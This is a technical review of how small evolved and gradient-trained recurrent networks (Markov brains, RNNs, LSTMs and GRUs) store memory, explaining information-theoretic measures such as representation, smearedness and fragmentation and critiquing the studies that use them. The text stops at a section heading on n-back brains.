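# Concentrated and Distributed Memory in Evolved and Gradient-Trained Neural Networks

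## The networks, the memory tasks and the basic information measures

A neural network with memory stores information about its past in hidden nodes, which are neither sensors nor outputs and which carry state from one time step to the next. Memory is concentrated when one or very few nodes hold a given piece of information, and distributed when the information is spread across many. Much of the research uses small networks, with eight or ten hidden nodes, because researchers can record every node in them at every step and work out which nodes hold which information.

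Suppose a network has to remember one bit of information, such as whether a light was on a moment ago. It can store the bit in one node, which is 1 if the light was on and 0 if it was off, or copy the bit into three nodes. It can also split the bit between two nodes using exclusive-or (XOR), the logical operation that gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. One node then holds a random bit, and the other holds the opposite value if the light was on and the same value if it was off.

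The three networks can behave identically but look different when inspected one node at a time. With a single storage node, the bit is in one place, and a knockout (setting that node to zero) destroys the memory. With three copies, the bit is in three places, and knocking out one copy may change nothing because two others remain. With the XOR split, neither node reveals the bit on its own, because each is 1 half the time whether the light was on or off. Knocking out either node still destroys the memory, so a search through single nodes can miss a memory that the network depends on. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, found this kind of storage in networks they had evolved, with a later input bit in the role of the random one. They call it encryption and compare it to a one-time pad, a cipher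 whose message is unreadable without the key.

### How four kinds of network carry state

A Markov brain is a network of logic gates that read and write a shared row of nodes. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes this row as a buffer containing the sensors, hidden nodes and outputs. At each update, all the gates read the buffer at time t in parallel and write the buffer for time t+1. A gate typically has at most four inputs and four outputs, and a table fixes its output for every input pattern. For example, a gate with two inputs and two outputs might write the AND of its inputs to one node and their XOR to another. If two gates write to the same binary node, the node takes the OR of the two values. In the memory studies described here, the nodes are binary and the gates deterministic. Other Markov brains, including the earliest, have probabilistic gates, and newer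 versions also allow continuous node values.

The wiring of a Markov brain evolves along with the tables and is usually sparse, because each gate connects to only a few nodes. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) point out in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* that a node returns to 0 at the next update if no gate sets it. A bit therefore lasts for several steps only if a gate writes it again at every step, either to the same node or to another.

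A simple recurrent network (RNN) computes each new hidden state from the current sensor readings and the whole previous hidden state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of sensor readings, $h_{t-1}$ is the list of previous hidden values, $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, and $b$ is a list of constant offsets. The network is fully connected, meaning every hidden node receives input from every sensor and every hidden node. The tanh function squeezes each sum into the range from −1 to 1, so the nodes are continuous. The RNNs of Bohm and colleagues are an exception. They turn negative values into 0 and positive ones into 1 between steps, because earlier work had found that this improved performance at one of their tasks. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, stress that such a unit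 replaces its entire content at each step. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) likens this to a processor that rewrites all its registers with every instruction. The network can therefore remember a bit only if its weights reconstruct that bit at every step.

RNNs also differ from Markov brains in a way that matters for encryption. A logic gate in a Markov brain can compute the XOR of two nodes in a single step, since its table can contain any pattern. A single tanh node can't do this, because no weighted sum of two bits is high when they differ and low in both cases where they agree. An RNN can still compute XOR, but it needs several nodes and more than one step.

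Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks add a second stream of state, the cell state $c_t$, which changes by partial erasure and addition. In the standard form that *Simplified Gating in Long Short-term Memory (LSTM) Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) sets out, the update is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. The three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the sensors and the previous hidden state with a separate set of weights for each gate. The forget gate $f_t$ scales down the old cell state, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network. All the values are continuous. With a forget gate of 0.99, about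 37 per cent of a stored value remains after 100 steps; with 0.9, less than a hundredth of one per cent does. The original LSTM of 1997 had no forget gate. According to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015), its cells fed back into themselves with a fixed weight of 1, and forget gates came in 2000.

The wiring of an LSTM allows a memory to stay in one cell or spread to others. Along the cell stream, each cell keeps only its own old value, so a bit can in principle stay in one cell indefinitely. But every gate takes the full hidden state as input, and *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) notes that the hidden state contains information from all the cells. Information that one cell outputs to the hidden state can therefore reach the others at the next step.

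Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU) as a simpler relative of the LSTM. It has two gates and no separate cell state. In the notation of Chung and colleagues,

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

where $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate for the new state. The update gate $z_t$ sets the mix of old and new. A reset gate decides how much of the previous state enters the candidate. (In the original paper $z_t$ has the opposite meaning, so that a value near 1 keeps the old content.) A GRU is continuous, and its gates and candidates read all sensors and all hidden nodes. Since it has no output gate, it exposes its whole memory to every other unit at every step, whereas an LSTM cell can hold something back.

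### Evolution and backpropagation

A genetic algorithm improves networks by mutation and selection, and requires only a score for each network on the task. Marstaller and colleagues kept a population of 100 networks, each encoded in a genome, a list of integers between 0 and 255. For a Markov brain, a particular pair of integers marks the start of a gene, and the numbers after it specify one gate's number of inputs and outputs, the nodes they connect to, and the contents of its table. For an RNN or an LSTM with fixed wiring, the genome encodes the weights instead. In each generation the algorithm tests every network on the task, copies networks into the next generation in proportion to their scores, and mutates the copies. Each correct decision multiplied a network's score by 1.1 and each wrong one divided it by 1.1, so correcting one mistake raised the score by 21 per cent. Each position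 in the genome had a 0.5 per cent chance of changing to a random value, and mutation occasionally deleted a stretch of 256 to 512 positions or copied it elsewhere in the genome. After 10,000 generations the researchers traced the best network's ancestry back to a random starting genome, and they repeated the whole process 200 times.

Backpropagation works on one network and uses much more information about each mistake. For every weight, it calculates how a small change would affect the output error. A training algorithm such as gradient descent shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. In a recurrent network, the calculation runs backward through the time steps, and each step multiplies the error signal by some factor. If the factor is one half, ten steps leave about a thousandth of the signal, and training can hardly connect an output with an input that arrived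 ten steps earlier. Chung and colleagues report that gradients mostly vanish in this way and occasionally explode, and they scaled down any gradient that grew too large. A forget gate close to 1 keeps the factor close to 1, so the signal in an LSTM can pass through many steps without decaying, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Backpropagation requires a network whose output changes smoothly with its weights, so it cannot train a table of zeros and ones. It can train RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs, and *Empirical Analysis of Limits for Memory Distance in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) reports training all three by gradient descent to memorise random sequences.

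The choice of optimiser thus depends partly on the choice of network. Evolution can produce any of the four architectures. There was no deep-learning method for training Markov brains when Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) compared them with RNNs and LSTMs in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, so the researchers evolved all three. Any difference they found between the architectures therefore cannot come from using evolution for some and backpropagation for others. But the comparison provides little evidence about how a gradient-trained LSTM stores information.

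### Two memory tasks

In the n-back task, a network receives one random bit per step and has to repeat earlier bits after set delays. Bohm and colleagues used a version with one sensor and five outputs, which had to show the bits from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps before. They did not score the first eight steps of a sequence, so that the network could fill its memory. Guessing gets half the answers right on average. The task requires only storage, since no output depends on a combination of bits. Because every bit must be output eight steps later, the network has to hold roughly the last eight bits at all times. They gave it eight hidden nodes with binary memory, which leaves little or no room for spare copies, even if the training method favours them.

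Block catching is a simple video game in which an agent at the bottom of a grid can move left or right while a block falls diagonally towards it. The left and right edges of the grid join up. In the basic version, the agent must catch small blocks, two units wide, and avoid large ones, four units wide. It has two upward-looking sensors on the left, two on the right, and a blind spot two units wide between them. A small block over the two left sensors switches on only those two, as does a large block covering them and the blind spot. In the version of Marstaller and colleagues, only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identify the block's size, and no single pattern gives its direction of movement. The agent must compare readings from at least two time points, and often has to move to get a better view.

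The details of block catching vary between studies. The grid was 20 by 20 for Marstaller and colleagues and 16 wide by 32 high for Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami. Bohm and colleagues added blocks three units wide, which the agent had to catch if they moved right and avoid if they moved left, so that size and direction both mattered. Unlike n-back, block catching combines memory with interpretation and action. It also provides no correct move at each step from which to compute an error, which was a second reason the 2018 study used evolution, though it mentions deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, as a possible alternative. A third kind of test is time-series classification, which Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) used with several recurrent architectures in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*.

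### Entropy and shared information

To say how much a node holds about a past event, researchers use Shannon's information theory. Its starting point is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. If a variable X takes its possible values with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two independent fair coins together have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads only one time in six has 0.65 bits, because its result is usually easy to guess. For a network, the researcher runs all the trials, records every node at every step, and uses the frequency of each state as its probability.

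Mutual information is the entropy that two variables share:

$$I(X:Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair taken as one variable. Take the top face and the bottom face of a tossed coin. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, but the pair also has only 1 bit, since either face determines the other. The shared information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For two separately tossed coins it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

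Conditional mutual information, $I(X:Y|Z)$, is the information X and Y still share once Z is known. Knowing Z can lower the shared information. If X and Y are the two faces of a tossed coin and Z is a photograph of how it landed, Z already determines both faces, so $I(X:Y|Z)$ is 0. Knowing Z can also raise the shared information. If X and Y are tosses of two separate fair coins and Z is whether they match, X and Y share no information by themselves, but once Z is known, each determines the other, so $I(X:Y|Z)$ is 1 bit. The difference $I(X:Y) - I(X:Y|Z)$ is the information common to all three variables, written $I(X:Y:Z)$. It is 1 bit in the photograph example and −1 bit in the matching example, so it can be negative, unlike $I(X:Y)$ and $I(X:Y|Z)$.

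### Representation

A hidden node may share information with the world for a dull reason: it may simply repeat what a sensor shows at that moment. Marstaller and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Neural Computation* in 2013, give the example of a digital camera. Its internal state matches the scene in front of it very well, but that state is fully determined by the light coming in, and the camera has learned nothing that could affect what it does next. They wanted a measure that excludes such copies, and so they defined representation, R, as the information that internal states hold about the world given the sensor readings. In the notation of the 2018 study, with W for the world, B for the hidden nodes and S for the sensors,

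$$R = H(W:B|S) = H(W:B) - I(W:B:S)$$

where $H(W:B)$ is another way of writing the mutual information of W and B. Three cases with one hidden node and one fair world bit show how the subtraction works.

| Case | H(W:B) | I(W:B:S) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor shows the bit and the node copies the sensor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The sensor has gone blank and the node still holds the bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
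| The sensor shows an unrelated random bit, and the node holds the XOR of that bit and the world bit | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The copying node contributes nothing to R, and the node that holds what the sensor no longer shows contributes one bit. In the third case, the node appears uninformative on its own but becomes informative when combined with the sensor reading. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami state that $I(W:B:S)$ is mostly negative. When it is negative, the mutual information between nodes and world understates what the nodes hold.

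B can stand for all the hidden nodes together or for a single one. Measuring R node by node shows how much nodes and features overlap, but when a feature is encoded as the XOR of two hidden nodes, each node alone has an R of zero while the pair has one bit. The features in W must also be chosen. The block-catching world of Marstaller and colleagues has 1,600 possible states, which they reduced to four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor is active, whether the block is to the left or right, whether it is large or small, and which way it moves. They acknowledge that this list reflects their own view of what matters. A network that relied on some other feature could have a low R even if it remembered a lot. The agent can also keep information outside its network. Bohm and colleagues suggest that their agents may have moved so that their sensors kept receiving the information they needed,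 which R excludes by design.

Marstaller and colleagues evolved 200 Markov brains and 200 networks of tanh nodes, whose wiring also evolved, on the block-catching task. Average R rose over the generations in both groups. At the end, Markov brains with higher R tended to perform better (a rank correlation of 0.55), but R and performance were not significantly related among the tanh networks (−0.10). Eighteen Markov brains made all 80 decisions correctly, while the best tanh network made 77 correctly. The researchers suspect that memories are harder to form with tanh nodes than with arbitrary logic.

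The measurement may also have played a part. To calculate R for the tanh networks, Marstaller and colleagues turned every hidden value below zero into 0 and every other value into 1. Merging values can lose information about the world but can't add any, so the R they report for a continuous network is a lower limit. For example, a node that stored the block's size as the difference between 0.2 and 0.8 would score zero, because both values become 1. They argue that the rounding introduces no bias because its correction terms cancel, but that argument is exact only for very fine rounding, and rounding to two values is the coarsest possible.

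## Smearedness: how much nodes and features overlap in three evolved architectures

The R of a whole network measures how much information its hidden nodes hold about the world, but a network with one memory node and a network with ten copies of that node can have the same R. To locate the information, researchers calculate R separately between each hidden node and each feature of the world. Marstaller and colleagues did this for a Markov brain that played block catching perfectly. Some of its nodes held information about a single feature and others about several, and the pattern changed as the brain evolved. They described such representations as "smeared" over several nodes but did not quantify the smearing. In 2018 Hintze and colleagues proposed a measure called smearedness and used it to compare Markov brains, LSTMs and RNNs.

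### Building the representation matrix

The calculation starts from a recording of the sensors, the hidden nodes and the world at every step of every trial. The 2018 version of block catching has 64 starting conditions and a block falls for 32 steps, so one network yields about 2,000 recorded moments.

Hintze and colleagues described the world by three yes-or-no features: whether the block is small or large, whether it is to the agent's left or right, and whether it is moving left or right. They dropped the fourth feature of the earlier study, whether any sensor is active. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, explains that agents typically did not evolve representations of whether the block was above them. This is unsurprising given the definition of R, because the current sensor readings already determine whether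 a sensor is active, and a hidden node cannot add information about it.

The next step is to calculate R for one feature and one node at a time. With $W_f$ for feature f, $B_n$ for hidden node n and S for all the sensors together, the result is

$$M_{f,n} = H(W_f:B_n|S)$$

Kirkpatrick shows that R reduces to four entropies. For a single node and feature, the formula is

$$M_{f,n} = H(S,W_f) + H(S,B_n) - H(S) - H(S,W_f,B_n)$$

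Suppose the sensors are blank throughout, so that $H(S)$ is 0 and S drops out of the other terms. Half the blocks are large. The node is 1 in three quarters of the moments with a large block and in one quarter of the moments with a small one. The feature and the node each have an entropy of 1 bit, and their joint entropy is 1.81 bits. The entry is therefore 1 + 1 − 1.81 = 0.19 bits, even though the node matches the block's size three times out of four.

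The representation matrix M has one row per feature and one column per node, so three features and ten hidden nodes give it 30 entries. Hintze and colleagues suggest that a person designing a network by hand would probably give each feature its own node. M would then have three large entries and zeros everywhere else.

### Two ways to add up the overlap

Smearedness measures how far a matrix departs from that arrangement. The overlap between two entries is the smaller of the two. Hintze and colleagues give the example of a node that holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 bits about location and 0.3 bits about size. Direction overlaps with location by 0.2 and with size by 0.2, and location overlaps with size by 0.3. These overlaps add up to a score of 0.7 for the node.

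Adding these scores over all nodes gives the first kind of smearedness, the overlap between features within nodes:

$$S_{\text{features}} = \sum_{n} \sum_{f<g} \min(M_{f,n}, M_{g,n})$$

It is high when the same node holds information about several features. The second kind is the overlap between nodes within features:

$$S_{\text{nodes}} = \sum_{f} \sum_{m<n} \min(M_{f,m}, M_{f,n})$$

The second sum is high when several nodes hold information about the same feature. For a matrix of three features and ten nodes, the first sum has 30 comparisons and the second has 135. One sum can be high while the other is low, as these small cases show.

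| What the network stores | Overlap between features | Overlap between nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Three features, one full bit each, in three separate nodes | 0 | 0 |
| Only the block's size, one full bit, copied into three nodes | 0 | 3 |
| A third of a bit about each of three features, all in one node | 1 | 0 |
| A third of a bit about each of three features in each of three nodes | 3 | 3 |

Hintze and colleagues swap their two smearedness labels between their text and their equations. Their text uses "concept-smearedness" ($S_C$) for nodes that store several features and "node-smearedness" ($S_N$) for features spread across several nodes. But their equation for $S_C$ sums the overlap between nodes, and their equation for $S_N$ sums the overlap between features within nodes. Kirkpatrick uses $S_N$ as the equation defines it. He reports that the two sums broadly correlate in evolved networks,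 and he mostly uses $S_N$ alone.

A node's largest entry never affects its overlap between features, because the smaller value decides each comparison. A node with 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 bits therefore scores 0.7, although one feature clearly dominates it. The overlap between nodes grows steeply with copying, since two perfect copies of a bit score 1, three score 3 and ten score 45. M covers nodes only individually, so a feature stored as the XOR of two nodes adds nothing to either overlap sum.

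### The 2018 comparison

Hintze and colleagues were concerned that image classifiers can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Earlier researchers had suggested that this weakness is linked to how these networks spread information about an object across a whole layer of nodes instead of storing it in individual ones. Hintze and colleagues suspected that RNNs and LSTMs also spread their information widely and that Markov brains do not.

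They evolved 400 separate populations of 100 networks for each architecture, over 10,000 generations. Each network faced all 64 combinations of two block widths (two or four units), two directions and 16 starting locations. The scoring was the same as in the earlier study, except that the factor per decision was 1.05 instead of 1.1. Every network had four sensors, two outputs and ten hidden nodes, and all the genomes underwent the same kinds of mutation.

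RNNs and LSTMs improved faster than Markov brains at first but had slightly more trouble reaching a perfect score. All groups improved little after about 7,500 generations. Hintze and colleagues then calculated smearedness for the networks that made all 64 decisions correctly.

| Architecture | Perfect performers out of 400 | Smearedness (both sums) | Nodes holding block direction |
|---|---|---|---|
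| Markov brain | 154 | Lowest | A few, which evolution fixed on early |
| LSTM | 64 | Middle | A few main ones with traces in others, changing throughout |
| RNN | 130 | Highest | Nearly all, occasionally with a few stronger ones |

To see how these patterns arose, they traced ten randomly chosen networks of each type back through their ancestors and drew the matrix at every hundredth generation. In Markov brains, particular hidden nodes came to hold the information about direction early in evolution and kept it. In RNNs, nearly every node held some of it. Like Markov brains, LSTMs had a few nodes with clear information about particular features, but more information was spread over other nodes, and the amount in each node kept changing until the end.

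Hintze and colleagues attribute the shifting to the wiring. A mutation in a Markov brain's gate directly affects only the nodes the gate writes to, of which there are at most four. A mutation to one weight in an LSTM changes the value of one node, but every gate reads that node at the next step, so the change can alter what all the other nodes hold. The perfect LSTMs evidently kept or regained their performance while their memories moved. A map of the direction memory in such an LSTM, made at one point in its evolution, would have been unreliable a few hundred generations later.

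### What the ranking says about architecture

Hintze and colleagues point out that the ranking applies only to evolved networks. It allows comparisons between the three architectures, but some pairs are more informative than others.

The difference between LSTMs and RNNs is easier to interpret. Both have continuous values and full connections, and evolution adjusted only their weights, so sparse wiring can't explain the LSTMs' lower score. The lower score fits the design of the LSTM cell, which keeps its own old value from step to step, whereas an RNN recomputes every value from a mixture of all the others.

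Markov brains differ from the other two architectures in having binary nodes, gates that can compute any logical function, and sparse wiring that evolves. Hintze and colleagues consider the wiring a likely cause of the low smearedness. Kirkpatrick makes the argument more fully: a Markov brain starts with few connections and tends to keep new ones only if they help, while each layer of an RNN passes its information to every node of the next. But no group in the experiment had tanh nodes with sparse wiring, or logic gates with full wiring, so the effect of the wiring can't be separated from that of the nodes.

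Some independent evidence suggests that wiring matters. Marstaller and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, whose data they did not publish, in which networks of tanh nodes with fixed wiring improved at the task while their R stayed almost constant. When the wiring could evolve too, R rose over the generations. The networks with evolving wiring would be a suitable control group for the 2018 comparison, but the study predates smearedness and reports only their R. To test whether rewarding R speeds up evolution, Kirkpatrick later evolved Markov brains whose gates were small tanh networks. These brains would also be a suitable control group.

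Full wiring may also produce smearing that has little to do with memory. A Markov brain can leave a hidden node unused, in which case the node stays at 0 and adds nothing to either sum. In an RNN, this can happen only if evolution drives the relevant weights close to zero, so each node will usually share some information with the recent past even if the network doesn't use it. Hintze and colleagues found that total R rose over the generations in the perfect performers, but note that it had changed only slightly in the RNNs of their earlier work. They suggest that an RNN probably holds some information from the start and has to evolve to use it. If so, part of the smearing in RNNs could be a by-product of the wiring, since the matrix shows whether information is present in a node, not whether the agent's behaviour depends on it.

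The hidden nodes of the three types are not strictly equivalent either. A Markov brain's gates can read its two output nodes, and in the perfect Markov brain that Marstaller and colleagues analysed, those outputs could serve as memory. The RNN copies only its ten hidden values back into the input. Because the matrix covers only hidden nodes, it could miss part of a Markov brain's memory while including all of an RNN's. LSTMs carry two streams of state, the cell (C) and the hidden values (h). Hintze and colleagues set the number of hidden states "(C and h)" to ten, which could mean ten in each stream or ten altogether. Kirkpatrick describes the second arrangement for his own work. If the measured nodes come from both streams, the same memory can appear in both a cell and the hidden value it produces, which alone would raise the overlap between nodes.

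### The effect of total representation

Neither sum is adjusted for the total amount of representation in a network. If every entry in a matrix doubles, both sums double, although the information is distributed as before. For example, a network with 0.1 bits in all 30 places has an overlap between features of 3, while one with 0.2 bits in all 30 places has an overlap of 6. A network can therefore rank as more smeared partly because it has more representation in total.

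Dividing the overlap between features by the sum of all the entries in the matrix would remove this effect. With three features, this ratio is 0 if each node holds information about only one feature, and reaches its maximum of 1 if each node holds equal amounts about all three. The node in the worked example scores 0.7 divided by 1.0, or 0.7, and would still score 0.7 if all its entries were half as large. With ten nodes, the overlap between nodes can be at most 4.5 times the sum of the entries.

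Hintze and colleagues report no such ratio. They do show the matrices of all the perfect performers, shaded by relative rather than absolute values. RNNs look the most smeared in these pictures and Markov brains the most distinct. If each network was scaled separately, the pictures suggest that the ranking would hold after correcting for quantity. However, the paper does not explain the scaling, and judging shades of grey by eye gives weaker evidence than calculating the ratio.

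### Selection, behaviour and rounding

Restricting the analysis to perfect performers ensures that all the networks compared are equally good at the task, but it leaves only 39 per cent of the Markov brains, 33 per cent of the RNNs and 16 per cent of the LSTMs. If heavy smearing makes a perfect score harder to reach, the successful LSTMs would be less smeared than LSTMs in general, and the averages would understate smearedness most for LSTMs, because the fewest of them qualify. The averages behind the ranking can't show whether this happened, because they exclude the failed networks. Hintze and colleagues include imperfect performers in one plot, of smearedness against robustness to sensor noise, but they do not compare successful and failed networks of the same type.

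An agent's behaviour can also create overlap between features. If an agent always avoids large blocks by moving to their left, they will be on its right late in each fall. A node that stores only size then also shares information with location, so it has two entries in the matrix. If the two features matched perfectly, the node would have 1 bit about each and an overlap of 1, despite storing a single bit. Conditioning on the sensors doesn't remove this overlap when the sensors are blank. So two networks that store the same thing in the same way could have different scores because their agents move differently. Hintze and colleagues did not compare how the three types played.

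Rounding is a further uncertainty for the continuous networks only. An entropy calculation based on counting needs a limited number of distinct states, so the values of a tanh node or an LSTM cell must be grouped first. The 2018 paper does not describe its grouping. Kirkpatrick's account of the method explains how to count states but gives no rule for continuous values. Marstaller and colleagues had rounded every value to 0 or 1.

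The direction of the error depends on the rule. Coarse rounding can only lower the matrix entries and the two sums. If Hintze and colleagues kept the two-group rule, their scores for RNNs and LSTMs are probably too low, and the real gap between these networks and Markov brains is at least as wide as the one they report. A very fine division would raise the scores instead. With about 2,000 recorded moments and many decimal places, a large share of the values might occur only once. A value that occurs once coincides with exactly one size, one location and one direction, so a continuous node would appear to determine all three features even if its values were noise. The binary nodes of a Markov brain would be almost unaffected. Hintze and colleagues had used the coarse rule before, so it is the likelier one, but the ranking would be much more secure if the paper had stated which rule they used.

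### Brains built from genetic-programming trees

Kirkpatrick extended the measure to networks based on genetic programming, which evolves mathematical formulas structured as trees. The leaves are sensor values, hidden values or constants, each branching point performs an operation such as addition or a comparison, and the root outputs the result. Kirkpatrick reasoned that a tree can take in many values but must condense them into one, so tree-based brains might concentrate their representations better than RNNs do.

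An ordinary tree has no memory, so Kirkpatrick added it in three ways. A GP-Forest brain has a separate tree for each hidden node and each output, and every tree can read all the sensors and all the hidden values from the previous step. A GP-Vector brain has a single tree that takes the whole list of sensor, hidden and output values and returns a new list. The third type is a Markov brain whose gates compute mathematical functions instead of looking up logic tables. He gave all three types eight hidden nodes and evolved them for 40,000 generations in populations of 100, with 400 runs for each condition.

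The brains faced two tasks, block catching and number discrimination. In the second task, five sensors show a number between 0 and 5 by how many of them are active. After three further steps the sensors show a different number, and after another three the network has to report which of the two was larger. The features here are the two numbers and their order.

GP-Forest brains had the highest total R, followed by the Markov brains and then the GP-Vector brains. Kirkpatrick reports smearedness as the overlap between features within nodes. In block catching, the Markov and GP-Vector brains were only slightly smeared, while the GP-Forest brains were much more smeared. In number discrimination, both tree-based architectures, GP-Forest and GP-Vector, were more smeared than the Markov brains.

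Contrary to hopes, then, trees did not condense information compared with Markov brains. Evolving the wiring also doesn't seem to guarantee low smearedness, since the connections in a GP-Forest evolve too. However, the GP-Forest result has the same weakness as the 2018 ranking, because the brains with the highest smearedness also had the most representation to smear. A larger amount of representation doesn't explain the GP-Vector brains' score in number discrimination, because they had less total R than the Markov brains but a higher overlap. Their overlap may be higher because a single operation in a GP-Vector brain can change every value in the list together, which might mix features in a way that a gate with a few connections does not.

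Smearing did not visibly harm the GP-Forest brains. They performed about as well as the Markov brains in block catching and better in number discrimination, while the GP-Vector brains did worst at both tasks. Kirkpatrick concludes that GP-Forest brains smear their representations much less than RNNs do. That comparison relies on the 2018 RNNs, which had ten hidden nodes instead of eight, evolved for a quarter as many generations, and were analysed only if they performed perfectly. Smearedness is summed over nodes, so ten nodes give 25 per cent more terms than eight, even if the networks store information in the same way. A fair test would have required new RNNs evolved under the same conditions as the other brains.

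### Rewarding high or low smearedness

Kirkpatrick evolved Markov brains on the same two tasks with an added reward for either high or low smearedness, running each version of the reward 100 times. Neither reward improved performance. If low smearedness made a network better at its task, rewarding it should have helped.

He then used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that sorts networks into a grid and keeps the best performer in each cell. The grid's axes were R and smearedness, so a network competed only against networks with similar values of both. The grid also deals with the problem of quantity, because networks with similar R but different smearedness can be compared. In block catching, the cell with the best average performance had an R between 0.8 and 1.0 bits and a smearedness between 3.6 and 4.5. In number discrimination, it had an R between 1.0 and 1.2 and a smearedness between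 2.7 and 3.6. These smearedness values are several times larger than R because the sum counts the same information again for every node that holds it. Kirkpatrick describes both the R and the smearedness of the best networks as intermediate. Even among Markov brains, which had the lowest smearedness scores in 2018, the best networks did not keep their features as separate as possible.

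## Fragmentation: the smallest set of nodes that holds a memory

Smearedness measures nodes one at a time, so it doesn't count a memory that two nodes hold only jointly. Bohm and colleagues (*Entropy*, May 2022) developed fragmentation analysis to find such memories. It measures how well each possible combination of hidden nodes predicts a feature, then looks for the smallest combination that predicts it well enough.

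### Distinct informative sets and the threshold

Suppose $Y$ is a feature, such as whether a falling block is large, and $S$ is a set of hidden nodes. The calculation treats $S$ as one variable whose states are the patterns of 0s and 1s across its nodes, so three nodes make one variable with eight possible states. The mutual information $I(S:Y)$ measures how much the whole set reveals about $Y$, and it cannot exceed the feature's entropy $H(Y)$.

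The researcher picks a threshold θ between 0 and 1, the share of the feature's entropy that a set has to account for. S is a distinct informative set if

$$I(S:Y) \ge \theta H(Y)$$

and no smaller set within S also reaches the threshold. The second condition removes passengers. If nodes 2 and 7 together predict a feature, then nodes 2, 5 and 7 predict it as well, but node 5 isn't needed. Fragmentation is the number of nodes in the smallest distinct informative set:

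$$F_\theta(Y) = \min_{S} |S|$$

where S ranges over all the distinct informative sets for Y. A fragmentation of 1 means that some single node holds enough information about the feature. If all the hidden nodes together still fall short of the threshold, Bohm and colleagues set the fragmentation to −1.

Fragmentation can depend heavily on θ. Take three independent random nodes, A, B and C, and a feature that equals B when A is 0 and C when A is 1. Node B matches the feature three times out of four, so it holds 0.19 bits about it, and so does C. Node A alone holds none. Any two of the nodes hold 0.5 bits, and all three hold the full bit. The fragmentation is therefore 3 with θ = 1 and 2 with θ = 0.5, where each of the three pairs is a distinct informative set. With θ = 0.15 it is 1, because either B or C is enough.

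One of the paper's reviewers asked how the distinct informative set could be unique if θ can vary. It isn't unique, because the published definition allows several sets for the same feature even at a single θ. When there are several, one may be the source the network uses while another only mirrors it. The wiring can sometimes distinguish them, since a set with no connection to the node it predicts can't be the cause. This doesn't exclude any sets in a fully connected RNN, where every node is connected to every other.

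To see all the combinations at once, Bohm and colleagues draw up a fragmentation matrix, with a row for each feature and a column for each non-empty set of nodes. In the normalised version, each entry is

$$\hat{F}_{Y,S} = \frac{I(S:Y)}{H(Y)}$$

so that 0 means no information and 1 means perfect prediction. Normalising matters when features have different entropies. If one block in three is two units wide, the feature "this block is two units wide" has an entropy of only 0.92 bits, and a set that holds 0.46 bits about it gets an entry of 0.5.

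The single-node columns of this matrix resemble the representation matrix used to compute smearedness, except that representation excludes information already available from the current sensor readings. Fragmentation uses plain mutual information, so it also counts a hidden node that only copies a sensor. This difference disappears on the n-back task because the current input is a random bit unrelated to the earlier ones.

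### Searching from small sets to large

Bohm and colleagues search for the smallest set in order of size:

1. Calculate the entropy of the feature and multiply it by θ.
2. Calculate the mutual information between the feature and each single node. If any node reaches the threshold, stop, because the fragmentation is 1.
3. Otherwise test all pairs, then all sets of three, and so on, stopping at the first size at which a set succeeds.
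4. If the set of all the hidden nodes also fails, record −1.

The search is slowest when no set succeeds, because it then tests every set. Testing the full set first avoids this. Adding a node to a set never lowers its mutual information with the feature, so if the full set fails, every smaller set fails too.

A network with m hidden nodes has $2^m - 1$ non-empty sets, and the number grows quickly.

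| Hidden nodes | Pairs | Sets of exactly three | All non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 255 |
| 12 | 66 | 220 | 4,095 |
| 512 | 130,816 | 22,238,720 | about 10^154 |

In a network with eight nodes, a search that stops at sets of three needs at most 92 tests (8 singles, 28 pairs and 56 triples). With 512 nodes, the triples alone require over 22 million tests per feature, and there are 2.8 billion sets of four. Bohm and colleagues acknowledge that current computing power limits the method to small networks.

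A greedy search, which starts with the most informative single node and repeatedly adds the node that helps most, would save time but fails on the memories that fragmentation analysis is meant to find. If a feature is the XOR of two nodes, each node scores zero on its own, so single-node scores can't guide the search to either. To be sure of finding such a pair, a search has to test nodes in pairs.

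### Four brains that perform n-back perfectly

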